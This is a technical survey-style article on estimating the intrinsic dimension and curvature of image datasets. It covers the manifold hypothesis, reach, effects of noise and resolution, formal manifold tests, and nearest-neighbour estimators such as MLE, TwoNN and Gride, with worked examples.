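# Estimating the Intrinsic Dimension and Curvature of Image Manifolds

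## What dimension and curvature mean for a set of images

A digital image is a list of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. Each list is a point in a space with one coordinate per number, so a collection of images forms a cloud of points. Researchers in statistics and machine learning often assume that this cloud lies on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They then try to estimate two properties of the surface from a sample of images. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the surface, and its curvature describes how the surface bends. The term "intrinsic dimension" dates from work on signal processing in the 1960s. Researchers now use estimates of both properties as evidence in arguments about how neural networks learn.

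### A shape that moves

A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a white heart on a black background has 4,096 pixel values, but four numbers determine what it looks like: the heart's horizontal position, vertical position, angle and size. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) treats the pictures of one such shape from dSprites, a standard set of test images, as a four-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space. The two position coordinates and the size each vary over an interval, while the angle varies around a circle.

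The choice of a heart matters because turning a disc doesn't change its picture, so pictures of a disc would form a surface of only three dimensions. The dimension counts the independent ways in which the picture changes, which can be fewer than the controls on the program that draws it.

The surface is also curved. If the heart is in the top left corner of one picture and the bottom right corner of another, their pixel-by-pixel average shows two dim hearts. This average lies on the straight line between the two points but not on the surface, because no setting of the four numbers can produce it. Moving from one picture to the other along the surface means sliding the heart across the frame, and that path bends away from the straight line.

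The ambient dimension D is the number of coordinates in each data point, here 4,096. A manifold is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space close up around any of its points, as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. The number d is the manifold's intrinsic dimension, here four.

The tangent space at a point of a manifold is the flat d-dimensional space that best fits the manifold there. If the heart moves slightly to the right, some pixels along its edge brighten and others darken. The small changes across all 4,096 pixels form a direction in the ambient space. Moving the heart up, turning it and enlarging it give three more directions, and together the four span the tangent space at that picture. The remaining 4,092 directions, all at right angles to the tangent space, are the normal directions. Brightening one background pixel far from the heart is a move in a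 normal direction, since no small movement of the heart affects that pixel.

### Dimension from the probability of a small ball

Counting the controls works only for someone who knows what they are. A definition that needs no such knowledge starts from probability. Suppose that some process produces images at random, and let P(B(x, r)) be the probability that a new image lands within distance r of a given image x. The pointwise dimension at x, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, trace to work by Young in 1982, is

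d(x) = limit, as r shrinks to 0, of log P(B(x, r)) / log r

Two simple cases show why this gives the expected answer. Scatter points evenly along a line of length 1. The stretch within distance r of a point in the middle has length 2r, so the probability is 2r, and the ratio is

log(2r) / log r = 1 + log 2 / log r

As r shrinks, log r goes to minus infinity, so the second term vanishes and the limit is 1. If the points are instead spread evenly over a square of side 1, the ball is a disc of area πr², and the ratio becomes 2 + log π / log r, which tends to 2. On a d-dimensional manifold, the probability behaves like a constant times r to the power d, and the same steps give a limit of d.

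The constant's effect on the ratio shrinks slowly as the radius does. At r = 0.01 the ratio is 0.85 for the line and 1.75 for the square, and even at a radius of one millionth it is only 0.95 and 1.92. Comparing the probabilities at two radii removes the constant. Halving a small radius divides the probability by about 2 on the line, 4 on the square and 16 on the surface of heart pictures.

Uneven sampling changes the constant but not the exponent, provided that the density of points at x is neither zero nor infinite. Edges also change only the constant. The probability is r at the end of the line and πr²/4 at the corner of the square, so the limits are still 1 and 2. The pointwise dimension depends in principle on the probability distribution, but *On consistent estimation of dimension values* (2024) points out that many different distributions on the same set give the same value.

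The definition applies at a single point, so the dimension, called the local intrinsic dimension, may vary from point to point. A line joined to a sphere has local dimension 1 on the line and 2 on the sphere. Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, use this shape as an example of a set that is not a manifold, since a manifold has the same dimension everywhere.

Mathematicians also define dimension in other ways. Box-counting dimension, for instance, is determined by how fast the number of boxes of side ε needed to cover the set grows as ε shrinks. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) review the main definitions in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* and show that they agree on smooth manifolds.

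### A finite dataset has dimension zero

By this definition, every finite dataset has dimension zero. In a dataset of n distinct images, each with probability 1/n, the ball contains only x once r is smaller than the distance from x to its nearest neighbour. As r shrinks further, the probability stays at 1/n while log r falls without bound, so the ratio tends to 0.

The dimension of interest belongs to the distribution that produced the data, or strictly to its support, the region over which its probability is spread. It can't be defined as the dimension of the smallest surface through the data, because Binnie and colleagues observe that a single curve can always be drawn through every point, which would make every dataset one-dimensional. More generally, Berenfeld and Hoffmann (2019) note in *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* that infinitely many surfaces pass through any finite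 set of points. An estimator uses a sample to guess the dimension d of the unseen support. Statisticians call it consistent if the guess approaches the true d as the sample grows without limit, but this does not guarantee an accurate guess from a given finite sample.

The heart pictures form a four-dimensional surface only if pixels on the heart's edge take intermediate greys according to how much of them the heart covers. If every pixel were either black or white, sliding the heart by a hundredth of a pixel would usually change nothing, and the possible pictures would form a finite set of isolated points. Programmers call this use of greys anti-aliasing, and Koulakis and Seibold redrew the dSprites shapes with a better version of it before measuring their geometry.

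### Curvature and reach

To rule out the curve that passes through every data point, we need to limit how sharply a surface may bend. Curvature measures bending, and it is simplest to define for a circle. Someone who walks a distance s around a circle of radius R turns through an angle of s/R radians. The circle's curvature is the rate of turning, 1/R per unit of distance, which is zero for a straight line. A circle of radius 10 metres has a curvature of 0.1 per metre, so a walker turns nearly 6 degrees with each metre. Equivalently, after a short distance s, the circle is about s²/(2R) from its tangent line.

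On a manifold of higher dimension, the tangent space takes the place of the direction of travel, and extrinsic curvature is how fast the tangent space turns as one moves along the manifold. The second fundamental form describes this curvature in full. It takes a pair of tangent directions and returns a vector in the normal directions. When a tangent direction is paired with itself, the vector shows which way and how strongly the manifold curves away from its tangent space along that direction. Jones (2024), in *Manifold Diffusion Geometry*, writes the form as a set of symmetric d-by-d matrices of second derivatives, one for each normal direction. The heart pictures form a four-dimensional surface with 4,092 normal directions, so the form has 4,092 matrices with ten distinct entries each, or 40,920 numbers at every point.

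Scalar curvature compresses the bending into one number per point, and one can define it without mentioning the surrounding space. Mark out all the points within distance r of x, measuring distance along the manifold, and compare the volume of this ball with that of a flat ball of the same radius. Hickok and Blumberg (2023), in *An Intrinsic Approach to Scalar-Curvature Estimation for Point Clouds*, base their method on the relation

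(volume of the ball) / (volume of a flat ball) = 1 − S r² / (6(d + 2)) + terms of order r⁴

where S is the scalar curvature at x. Balls are smaller than flat ones where S is positive, as on a sphere, and larger where S is negative, as on a saddle. A sphere of radius R in ordinary space has S = 2/R². The effect is faint at small scales: a disc drawn on that sphere with a radius of R/10 falls short of the flat area by less than a tenth of one per cent.

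A sheet of paper rolled into a tube of radius R has extrinsic curvature but zero scalar curvature. Its tangent plane turns as one moves round the tube, so the extrinsic curvature is 1/R in that direction and zero along the tube's length. The scalar curvature S remains zero because rolling does not stretch the paper, so distances along the sheet and the areas of small discs drawn on it are the same as when it was flat. Jones's formula for surfaces in ordinary space gives the same result, since S is twice the product of the largest and smallest bending rates, here 1/R and 0. Rolling cannot turn the sheet into part of a sphere, because a sphere has positive S everywhere.

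The tube has S = 0 and still bends, so a scalar curvature of zero does not mean that the data lie in a flat subspace. With three or more dimensions, S is a sum over pairs of directions, so positive curvature in one pair can cancel negative curvature in another. Researchers have tried to estimate curvature from distances within the manifold alone and from how the manifold sits in the ambient space. *Computing the Riemannian curvature of image patch and single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2021) examines both approaches.

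Learning theory more often uses a third quantity, the reach. The reach of a manifold is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius R has reach R, because its centre is the only point equally near to all of the circle. An infinite flat sheet has infinite reach.

Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) prove in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* that a small reach has one of two causes. The manifold may bend sharply somewhere, which forces the reach to be small because the curvature can never exceed 1 divided by the reach. Or two separate parts of the manifold may pass close to each other, in what they call a bottleneck. If the sheet of paper is wound into a loose spiral with a gap of two millimetres between layers, its reach is at most one millimetre even if no part of the paper bends tightly, because a point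 midway between two layers has no single nearest point on the paper.

Requiring a minimum reach rules out the curve that threads through every data point. In a large cloud spread over a surface, such a curve has to double back on itself repeatedly, which gives it a very small reach. Berenfeld and Hoffmann prove that no method can reliably recover d from a sample without some lower limit on the reach. An estimate of dimension therefore depends on an assumption about curvature, even if it is unstated.

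### The manifold hypothesis

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data such as images lie on or near a manifold whose dimension d is much smaller than the ambient dimension D. For some collections of images, this is true more or less by construction. One widely used set contains 698 greyscale images of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels, in which only the camera position and the lighting change. According to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), researchers widely believe that the set's intrinsic dimension is three: two for the camera and one for the light.

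Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025), in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, use computer models of objects such as chairs and cars. Rotating an object gives its set of images three dimensions, and varying the position of a single lamp can add two more. They found that the surfaces traced out by rotation are smooth and clearly curved. They allow only one lamp because the set of all conceivable lighting conditions has infinitely many dimensions. So even here, d depends on what the person collecting the images lets vary.

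Nobody can write such a list of controls for ordinary photographs. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 coordinates, and the case for a small d is informal. Jones and Lanners argue that only certain directions of change from a given photograph lead to another natural image. Changing the background colour does, while changing pixels at random produces noise. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) adds that images vary smoothly with pose, lighting and the arrangement of the scene, and that their spatial coherence removes much of the freedom the pixel count suggests.

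These are good reasons to think that photographs fill a tiny part of the space available to them. They do not establish the dimension of that part, and even several thousand would be small beside 196,608. They also do not establish that the photographs form a manifold. Jones and Lanners insist that being low-dimensional and being a manifold are separate properties. Three lines meeting at a point, like the letter Y, form a one-dimensional set that is not a manifold. A sphere of 999,999 dimensions in a space of a million is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. Jones and Lanners think that most real data have branches and a dimension that varies from place to place. Schulte and Rügamer likewise describe the manifold hypothesis as still under debate, and some evidence suggests that images lie on several separate manifolds.

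### Why the two quantities matter

Much of the interest in d comes from the curse of dimensionality, which occurs when the number of examples needed to learn something grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Berenfeld and Hoffmann study how to estimate the probability density at a point from n samples. For a density with two derivatives, the error of standard methods shrinks like n to the power −2/(4 + D). With D = 4,096, halving the error would take 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as many samples. If the data lie on a sufficiently smooth manifold, a suitable method replaces D with d in the exponent, even when the manifold is unknown. Halving the error then takes 16 times as many samples at d = 4, and 4,096 times as many at d = 20.

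*On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (Takhanov, 2026) names kernel regression and nearest-neighbour regression as other methods that escape the curse of dimensionality. Both predict a value at a new point from the values at known points. Takhanov adds that there is not yet a general theory of algorithms that adapt to intrinsic dimension.

Such results depend on assumptions about curvature. The density result and standard theorems on reconstructing a manifold from samples both assume a reach above some fixed value. Koulakis and Seibold complain that the guarantees often depend on constants, including the reach, that nobody can check on realistic data. Someone who knows d but not the reach knows how fast the error should fall as the sample grows, but very little about how large it is to begin with.

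A small d and a limit on curvature do not guarantee that neural networks can be learned efficiently. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, construct one-dimensional curves that bend gently but are so long that they visit exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. On data from such curves, a broad class of learning algorithms, including gradient-based training, needs exponentially many queries to learn even a network with a single hidden layer. The result holds even if the reach grows with D, provided it grows more slowly than the square root of D. Limiting the manifold's total volume makes learning feasible, because a sample of manageable size then comes close to every part of the manifold and simple interpolation between samples is enough. Kiani and colleagues warn that real data may not meet that condition either.

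## Deciding what is being measured: one manifold, several, or none

Dimension is defined at each point, but most published estimates are a single number for a whole collection of images. That number is easy to interpret if the images form one manifold and contain no noise. Otherwise, it may average over parts of the set with different dimensions, or reflect pixel noise more than the set's shape.

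### Separate manifolds

A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but many image collections probably do not. For example, a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a handwritten 1. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes that images lie on several manifolds that do not touch and may differ in dimension. Allowing the dimension to differ is essential, because separate pieces that all have dimension d still form a d-dimensional manifold.

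Brown and colleagues tested for separation using generative networks that turn random noise into images through a continuous function. They proved that such a network cannot produce a set made of separate pieces if the noise comes from a connected region. If the classes of a dataset are separate, a single network will therefore produce some images that belong to no class, and a group of networks with one class each should do better. They gave both arrangements the same amount of computation and scored them by a standard measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, splitting the images by class lowered the score from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting them at random raised it to 23.7. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the class split lowered it from 146.7 to 133.3.

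Other datasets gave less clear results. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the random split scored slightly better than the class split, although the order reversed with a different type of network. On CIFAR-100 the class split did much worse than a single network, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having only 500 images per class. The class split's successes could also be explained by a single class being simpler to learn than the whole collection. The random split does not control for this, since each random part contains every class. It is also hard to tell from the experiment whether a gap is real or crossed by a thin bridge of rare images.

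The evidence that dimension differs between classes is more direct. Brown and colleagues applied the MLE estimator, which infers dimension from the distances between an image and its k nearest neighbours, to each class separately. In five of the six datasets (all but SVHN), the estimates varied widely between classes and much less between random subsamples of one class, so chance does not explain the spread. Hein and Audibert, in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd*, found a similar spread on MNIST with a different estimator, which gave a dimension of 8 for the digit 1 and 14 for the digits 3 and 8.

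A single average can hide differences in dimension within a dataset. Brown and colleagues used a network that generates pictures from 120 numbers to make 64,000 images of golden retrievers, whose estimated dimension was about 22. They then made another 64,000 with all but one of the 120 numbers held at zero. The true dimension of this second set is at most 1, and the estimate was about 3. For the two sets together, the estimate was 5, which is not close to the dimension of either. The estimator averages the reciprocals of the local values, which gives more weight to the smaller ones, so 22 and 3 combine to about 5.3. The Hausdorff dimension also assigns one number to a whole set, but Schulte and Rügamer point out that for a union it equals the dimension of the highest-dimensional piece, so the second set of images would not affect it.

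### Pieces of different dimension joined together

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis does not cover data whose dimension varies within one connected piece. Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that images typically behave this way. They drew 50,000 pictures, each 16 by 16 pixels, of a rectangle and a disc. One number set the rectangle's size and position, and another set the disc's. Where both shapes are visible, the pictures form a two-dimensional surface. Where the disc hides the rectangle or the rectangle lies outside the frame, changing the rectangle's number has no effect, so the pictures form a curve. The local dimension estimate was below 1.5 for 27% of the pictures. The curve and the surface are connected because a shape can slide out of sight gradually.

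Wang and Wang propose that image data lie near CW complexes. A CW complex is a set made by gluing together bounded manifolds, where the boundary of each consists of others of lower dimension. Hidden objects are one reason they give to expect this structure in photographs. Others include beards, which add ways for a portrait to vary when present, and deep shadow, which can make an object's details disappear.

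They also devised a test for data without known controls. Let m be the reciprocal of the local MLE estimate at an image, computed from its k nearest neighbours. Their indicator is

I_k = (k − 1) × (variance of m) / (mean of m)²

On a d-dimensional manifold with a smooth density, m has a mean of about 1/d and, through chance alone, a variance of about 1/((k − 1)d²), so I_k is close to 1 whatever d is. If the set mixes dimensions, the differences between its parts add variance that does not shrink as k grows. A set with 27% of its points on a curve and the rest on a surface should have an I_k of about 3.4 at k = 20 and 13 at k = 100. For the rectangle and disc, Wang and Wang measured 3.55 and 17.25.

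They then computed I_100 for single classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a set of clothing pictures. I_100 was well above 1 for every class they tested, but close to 1 for same-sized samples of points on randomly generated ellipsoids.

This is strong evidence against a single smooth manifold per class, at least at the scale of 100 neighbours. It is weaker evidence for CW complexes in particular, because the calculation behind I_k ≈ 1 also assumes that the density is nearly constant and the manifold nearly flat within each neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods of 100 images are not small in CIFAR-100, where they make up a fifth of a class. In one of Wang and Wang's own controls, I_k rose from 1.04 at k = 10 to 1.26 at k = 50, even though the images, which show two digits sliding sideways without overlapping or leaving the frame, form an ordinary two-dimensional surface. *Token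 embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025), which applies a different test to the word representations in language models, similarly cautions that rejecting a smooth structure does not reveal which irregular structure is present.

When measuring a new collection, it is useful to look at the spread of local estimates before averaging them. Some methods based on diffusion models can estimate the dimension at each image even where pieces of different dimension meet.

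### Noise and the choice of scale

Even data from a single manifold give different estimates at different scales if they contain noise. Independent random errors in the pixels move an image in all D directions, almost all of which are normal to the manifold. If each pixel's error has standard deviation σ, the image moves by about σ√D. The same quantity limits accuracy in the bounds Koulakis and Seibold derive for fitting a manifold to noisy data. For a 64-by-64-pixel image with brightness between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 per pixel moves the image by about 0.64, and two noisy copies of the same image are typically 0.9 apart.

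In neighbourhoods smaller than the scale of the noise, the points scatter in every direction, and the estimated dimension rises towards D, the dimension of the ambient space. In larger neighbourhoods the tangent directions dominate, until the manifold's bends and edges begin to distort the estimate. A correct estimate needs a range of scales between the noise and the bends, and some datasets have no such range.

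Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested dimension estimators before using them on a neural network. The test data were 500 points on spheres of dimension 1 to 8, placed in a 32-dimensional space with noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, gave 18.7 for the circle, whose dimension is 1. Across the eight spheres, it overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18. The average error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the estimates for the network.

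The spacing of the points explains the result for the circle. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points lie about 0.013 apart. Adly does not specify whether 0.05 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate or the overall size of the displacement. The noise moves a point by about 0.05 × √32, or 0.28, in the first case and by 0.05 in the second. Both are several times the spacing, so the noise largely determines which points are nearest neighbours.

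Adly blames the small sample, curvature at the scale of the neighbours and the high ambient dimension. For the circle, curvature cannot be the cause, because a circle of radius 1 departs from its tangent line by less than 0.0001 over a distance of 0.013. The ambient dimension matters only when there is noise, because placing a noiseless circle in 32 dimensions leaves all its distances unchanged. A larger sample would not help TwoNN, because with 5,000 points the spacing would fall to 0.0013 while the noise stayed the same. The remedy is to use more distant neighbours, but the range of usable distances on the circle is narrow. If the noise is 0.05 per coordinate, two noisy copies of one point are about 0.4 apart, so the neighbourhoods must be wider than 0.4 but still small compared with the radius of 1.

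### Rounding and resolution

Storing an image also changes the set, because most image files record each pixel value as one of 256 levels. Strictly speaking, even anti-aliased pictures then form a finite set, which has dimension zero. At larger scales, rounding acts much like noise. With values between 0 and 1, the typical rounding error is 0.0011 per value, which gives a total displacement of about 0.5 over the 196,608 values of a 256-by-256 colour photograph. Rounding displaces the heart pictures less, because it leaves their pure black background and pure white heart unchanged.

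Resolution also matters. Wang and Wang describe a distant school bus that covers only a few yellow pixels, so no other detail of the bus can affect the picture. When they shrank their pictures of sliding digits by random factors of up to four, I_50 rose from 1.26 to 3.44. Lowering the resolution of a whole dataset can also merge images that used to differ, and cannot add independent directions.

Lower resolution can still make estimation easier. Replacing each two-by-two block of pixels with its average halves the distances due to smooth differences between images, because there are a quarter as many pixels. Distances due to independent noise fall to a quarter, because averaging also halves the noise in each pixel. The noise is then half as large relative to the manifold.

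Other routine preparation can remove dimensions. In MNIST, every digit is centred in the frame by its centre of mass, which removes most of the variation in position. An estimate for MNIST therefore describes centred digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and the value for handwriting in general could differ.

### Noise or curvature

Hein and Audibert argue that an analyst with only a finite sample cannot, even in principle, identify the noise and remove it, because a strongly curved manifold can produce the same points.

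Hein and Audibert compared two sets in three-dimensional space. One is a curve that follows a circle of radius 1 while its height oscillates 150 times between −0.1 and 0.1. The other is a circle with random heights, which forms a two-dimensional strip. They drew 90 samples of each set at each sample size. For the strip, their estimator always returned the correct dimension, 2. For the curve, it returned the correct dimension, 1, in only 15 of the 90 samples with 400 points, but in 49 with 500 points and 86 with 600. The larger samples helped because 600 points provide four points per oscillation. With 600 points, a curve that oscillated ten times as often would again be hard to tell from a strip.

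Hein and Audibert say the same about fractals, which are sets with new detail at every magnification and can have a fractional dimension. No finite sample can distinguish a fractal from a smooth set with very high curvature. They therefore exclude both noise and fractals by assumption.

The oscillating curve has a curvature of 0.1 × 150², or 2,250, at its peaks, so its reach is less than 0.0005. An analyst who assumes a reach of at least 0.01 can therefore rule out the curve and keep the strip, but that assumption has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. The analyst must still decide whether the random height is measurement error, in which case the dimension is 1, or a real property of the objects, in which case it is 2.

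### Formal tests

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, turn these assumptions into explicit inputs. Their test applies to data within a ball of radius 1. The user supplies a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ, a tolerance ε for the mean squared distance between the data and the manifold, and an acceptable probability of error δ. The test then returns one of two conclusions:

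- There is a d-dimensional manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C whose mean squared distance from the data is at most Cε.
- There is no d-dimensional manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ whose mean squared distance from the data is at most ε/C.

Here C is a constant that depends only on d. At least one conclusion is always true. Both can be true in borderline cases, and then either is a correct answer.

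Without the limits on volume and reach, the first conclusion would be worthless, because some manifold would always fit, such as the curve through every data point. The two limits overlap because a large reach restricts how much of a manifold can fit into a bounded space, as Kiani and colleagues explain. Even with both limits, a positive result shows only that some manifold of the chosen dimension d lies near the data, and a smaller dimension might also work.

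The test is also far too expensive for images. Fefferman and colleagues show that it needs a sample of the order of

n = (N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where N = V (1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2))

The formula does not include the ambient dimension, so images with more pixels do not need a larger sample. The required sample does grow with the intrinsic dimension d, which appears in the exponents. With V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ images for d = 4 and 10²⁵ for d = 10. The bound on computing time grows exponentially with n.

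The limit on reach also excludes sets whose pieces cross. Some points close to a crossing are equally near to both pieces, so the reach is zero, as *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) notes. A set with crossings can still pass the test if a smooth manifold lies within the tolerance, so a positive result does not rule out crossings.

*Testing the Variety Hypothesis* (Lerario, Roos Hoefgeest and colleagues, 2025) explicitly allows crossings. It replaces manifolds with varieties, the solution sets of polynomial equations, and replaces the limits on volume and reach with a limit on the degree of the polynomials. Two crossing lines, for example, are the solutions of xy = 0, which has degree 2. The required sample grows only slightly faster than 1/ε², but the constants depend in an unspecified way on the ambient dimension, the dimension of the variety and the degree. Lerario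 and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm exists but do not construct one.

Tamai (2026), in *Testing Algebraic Complete Intersections*, constructs an explicit algorithm but excludes crossings. It considers only systems of equations that are at least a fixed distance from any system with an irregular solution set, so every candidate is again a smooth manifold. For a fixed tolerance, the required sample grows at most as D^(degree + 1). For the heart pictures and equations of degree 2, that power is 4,096³, or about 69 billion.

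## Estimating dimension from distances between neighbours

The pointwise dimension describes how fast the probability of a small ball grows with its radius. A large family of estimators measures that growth from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours in the sample. These methods don't need a list of controls or a trained network.

### The maximum-likelihood estimator

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) starts by modelling the n images near an image x as points on a flat d-dimensional patch with constant density f. A ball of radius r around x has volume V r^d, where V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, so it contains n f V r^d images on average. Each image has a small chance of landing in the ball, so the count nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of rare independent events.

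Both f and d are unknown, but ratios of distances do not depend on f. Let r_k be the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. Given r_k, the k − 1 closer neighbours fall evenly throughout the ball of that radius. Each of them is within distance t of x with probability (t/r_k)^d, the smaller ball's share of the volume. If r is the distance to one of these neighbours, setting t = r_k e^(−s) gives

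P(log(r_k / r) > s) = e^(−ds)

This is the exponential distribution with rate d, whose mean is 1/d. The log ratios average 1/2 in two dimensions and 1/20 in twenty. To estimate d, we divide 1 by the average of the k − 1 log ratios:

d_k(x) = (k − 1) / (log(r_k/r_1) + log(r_k/r_2) + … + log(r_k/r_(k−1)))

Levina and Bickel derive the same formula by finding the values of d and f that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed distances given d and f.

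On average, the formula somewhat overestimates the dimension, because a log-ratio average that happens to be small has a very large reciprocal. Under the model, the expected estimate is d(k − 1)/(k − 2). Replacing k − 1 with k − 2 in the formula removes this bias, and the corrected estimate has variance d²/(k − 3).

Suppose an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1.00, 1.10, 1.18 and 1.25. The natural logarithms of 1.25/1.00, 1.25/1.10 and 1.25/1.18 are 0.223, 0.128 and 0.058, which sum to about 0.409. The uncorrected estimate is 3/0.409, or about 7.3, and the corrected estimate is 2/0.409, or about 4.9. Neither is reliable, because at k = 4 the corrected estimate has a standard deviation as large as d. Moving the nearest neighbour from 1.00 to 1.05 would raise the corrected estimate from 4.9 to 5.6.

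### Combining the estimates from many images

Levina and Bickel get one number for a dataset by taking the ordinary average of the estimates at all the images, then averaging again over k from 10 to 20. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani objected to the first step in an online comment, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues recount in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (2022). If every image has the same d, maximizing the likelihood of the whole dataset means averaging the inverses of the estimates and inverting the result. Brown and colleagues combined their local estimates this way.

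The choice between averaging the estimates and averaging their inverses matters most when k is small. Under the model, an ordinary average of uncorrected estimates is too high by 12.5% at k = 10 and by a factor of 2 at k = 3, and its expected value is infinite at k = 2. Averaging the inverses makes this bias negligible in a large dataset. In Levina and Bickel's simulations with a five-dimensional Gaussian distribution, the estimates were far too high at very small k and close to 5 by k = 10. They attribute the high estimates to the Poisson approximation, but averaging the uncorrected estimates would produce the same pattern even if the approximation were exact.

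### Two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN. The method uses distances only up to each point's second nearest neighbour, so the density has to be roughly constant only over that range.

Let μ be the ratio r_2/r_1. Given r_2, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius, so it lies within r_2/μ of x with probability μ^(−d). The probability that the ratio is at most μ is therefore

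F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

Setting F(μ) to one half gives a median ratio of 2^(1/d). This is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.035 for d = 20 and 1.0035 for d = 200. At d = 200, half of all images have a second neighbour less than 0.35% further away than the first. Distinguishing d = 20 from d = 25 requires separating a median of 1.035 from one of 1.028. At high d, the estimate depends on differences in distance so small that rounding or image compression could change them.

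Rearranging the formula gives −log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ, a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios and estimate F(μ) as the fraction of images with a ratio of μ or less. They plot the left side against log μ and fit the line.

They leave out the largest 10% of ratios, because isolated points can have a second neighbour many times further away than the first. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution with d = 20, leaving these ratios out changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. For points spread evenly over a 14-dimensional cube, it changed the estimate only from 14.09 to 13.91. Denti and colleagues also give a maximum-likelihood version, (n − 1) divided by the sum of log μ over all images, which is almost exactly the average of inverses at k = 2. It comes with a confidence interval, but isolated points affect it fully unless the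 analyst removes them.

The plot is also a check on the model. *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution* reports a curve instead of a straight line for one family of proteins, because the distance measure between sequences could not exceed 1. TwoNN was not directly applicable to those distances. A straight line is weaker evidence that the estimate is right than a curve is that the model fails, since points that noise has scattered evenly in every direction also produce a straight line, with a slope near the ambient dimension D.

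### How many neighbours to use

For a single image, a larger k reduces the variance. The standard deviation of the corrected estimate is 24% of d at k = 20, and reducing it to 10% takes 103 neighbours. A neighbourhood that large is less likely to be flat and evenly filled, which introduces bias. In Levina and Bickel's simulations, the estimate fell below the true dimension as k grew. The shortfall shrank with sample size and grew with dimension. Binnie and colleagues also expected the bias to grow with k, but their tests did not always show this.

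Chance variation matters much less for a whole dataset. If the ratios at different images were independent, the standard error of the combined estimate would be about d/√(n(k − 1)), which is 1% of d for 10,000 images at k = 2. The ratios aren't fully independent, because nearby images share neighbours, but Levina and Bickel argue informally that the images still behave like n/k independent groups of k, so the variance falls in proportion to 1/n.

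With a large sample, bias determines the accuracy. Curvature and uneven density favour a small k, while noise favours a large one. No single k is best for every dataset, so it helps to see how the estimate changes as k varies.

### More distant neighbours and plateaus

Facco and colleagues change the scale by applying TwoNN to random subsets of the data, in which the points are further apart. This discards most of the sample. Gride, the method that Denti and colleagues propose, keeps every point and uses the ratio of the distances to two more distant neighbours, the n₁-th and the n₂-th. The density of this ratio μ is

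f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / (B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1))

where B is the beta function, a standard integral that makes the total probability 1. The formula is easier to understand through volumes. The ball that reaches the n₁-th neighbour fills a share μ^(−d) of the ball that reaches the n₂-th. For the first and second neighbours, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the formula reduces to TwoNN's. Denti and colleagues recommend n₂ = 2n₁, which centres the share on one half. The median ratio is then 2^(1/d) at every scale, but the share varies less from image to image as n₁ grows. Its standard deviation is 0.29 at n₁ = 1 and 0.035 at n₁ = 100. The estimate is the d that makes the observed ratios most probable, which a computer has to find numerically.

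Denti and colleagues tested this on 5,000 points along a spiral, a one-dimensional curve, with heavy noise in all three coordinates. TwoNN gave 2.99. Gride gave 3.01 with neighbours 2 and 4, 2.70 with neighbours 100 and 200, 1.56 with 250 and 500, and 0.997 with 750 and 1,500. The confidence interval around 1.56 was 1.557 to 1.562, which excludes the true dimension of 1, because these intervals measure chance variation and not bias.

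The last value is correct, but someone who did not know the answer would have little reason to trust it, because a neighbourhood of 1,500 points is 30% of the data. Denti and colleagues found that estimates for cubes of dimension 2 to 10 all fall towards 1 as the neighbourhoods approach the size of the dataset. A plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays constant, is better evidence. Gride's estimate did level off near 1 on a longer spiral with less noise.

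Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension of 50,000 points on a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, using subsets of different sizes. The estimate plateaued at 2 for subsets of about 1,000 points. Larger subsets gave higher values because of the noise, and very small ones gave values near 1.

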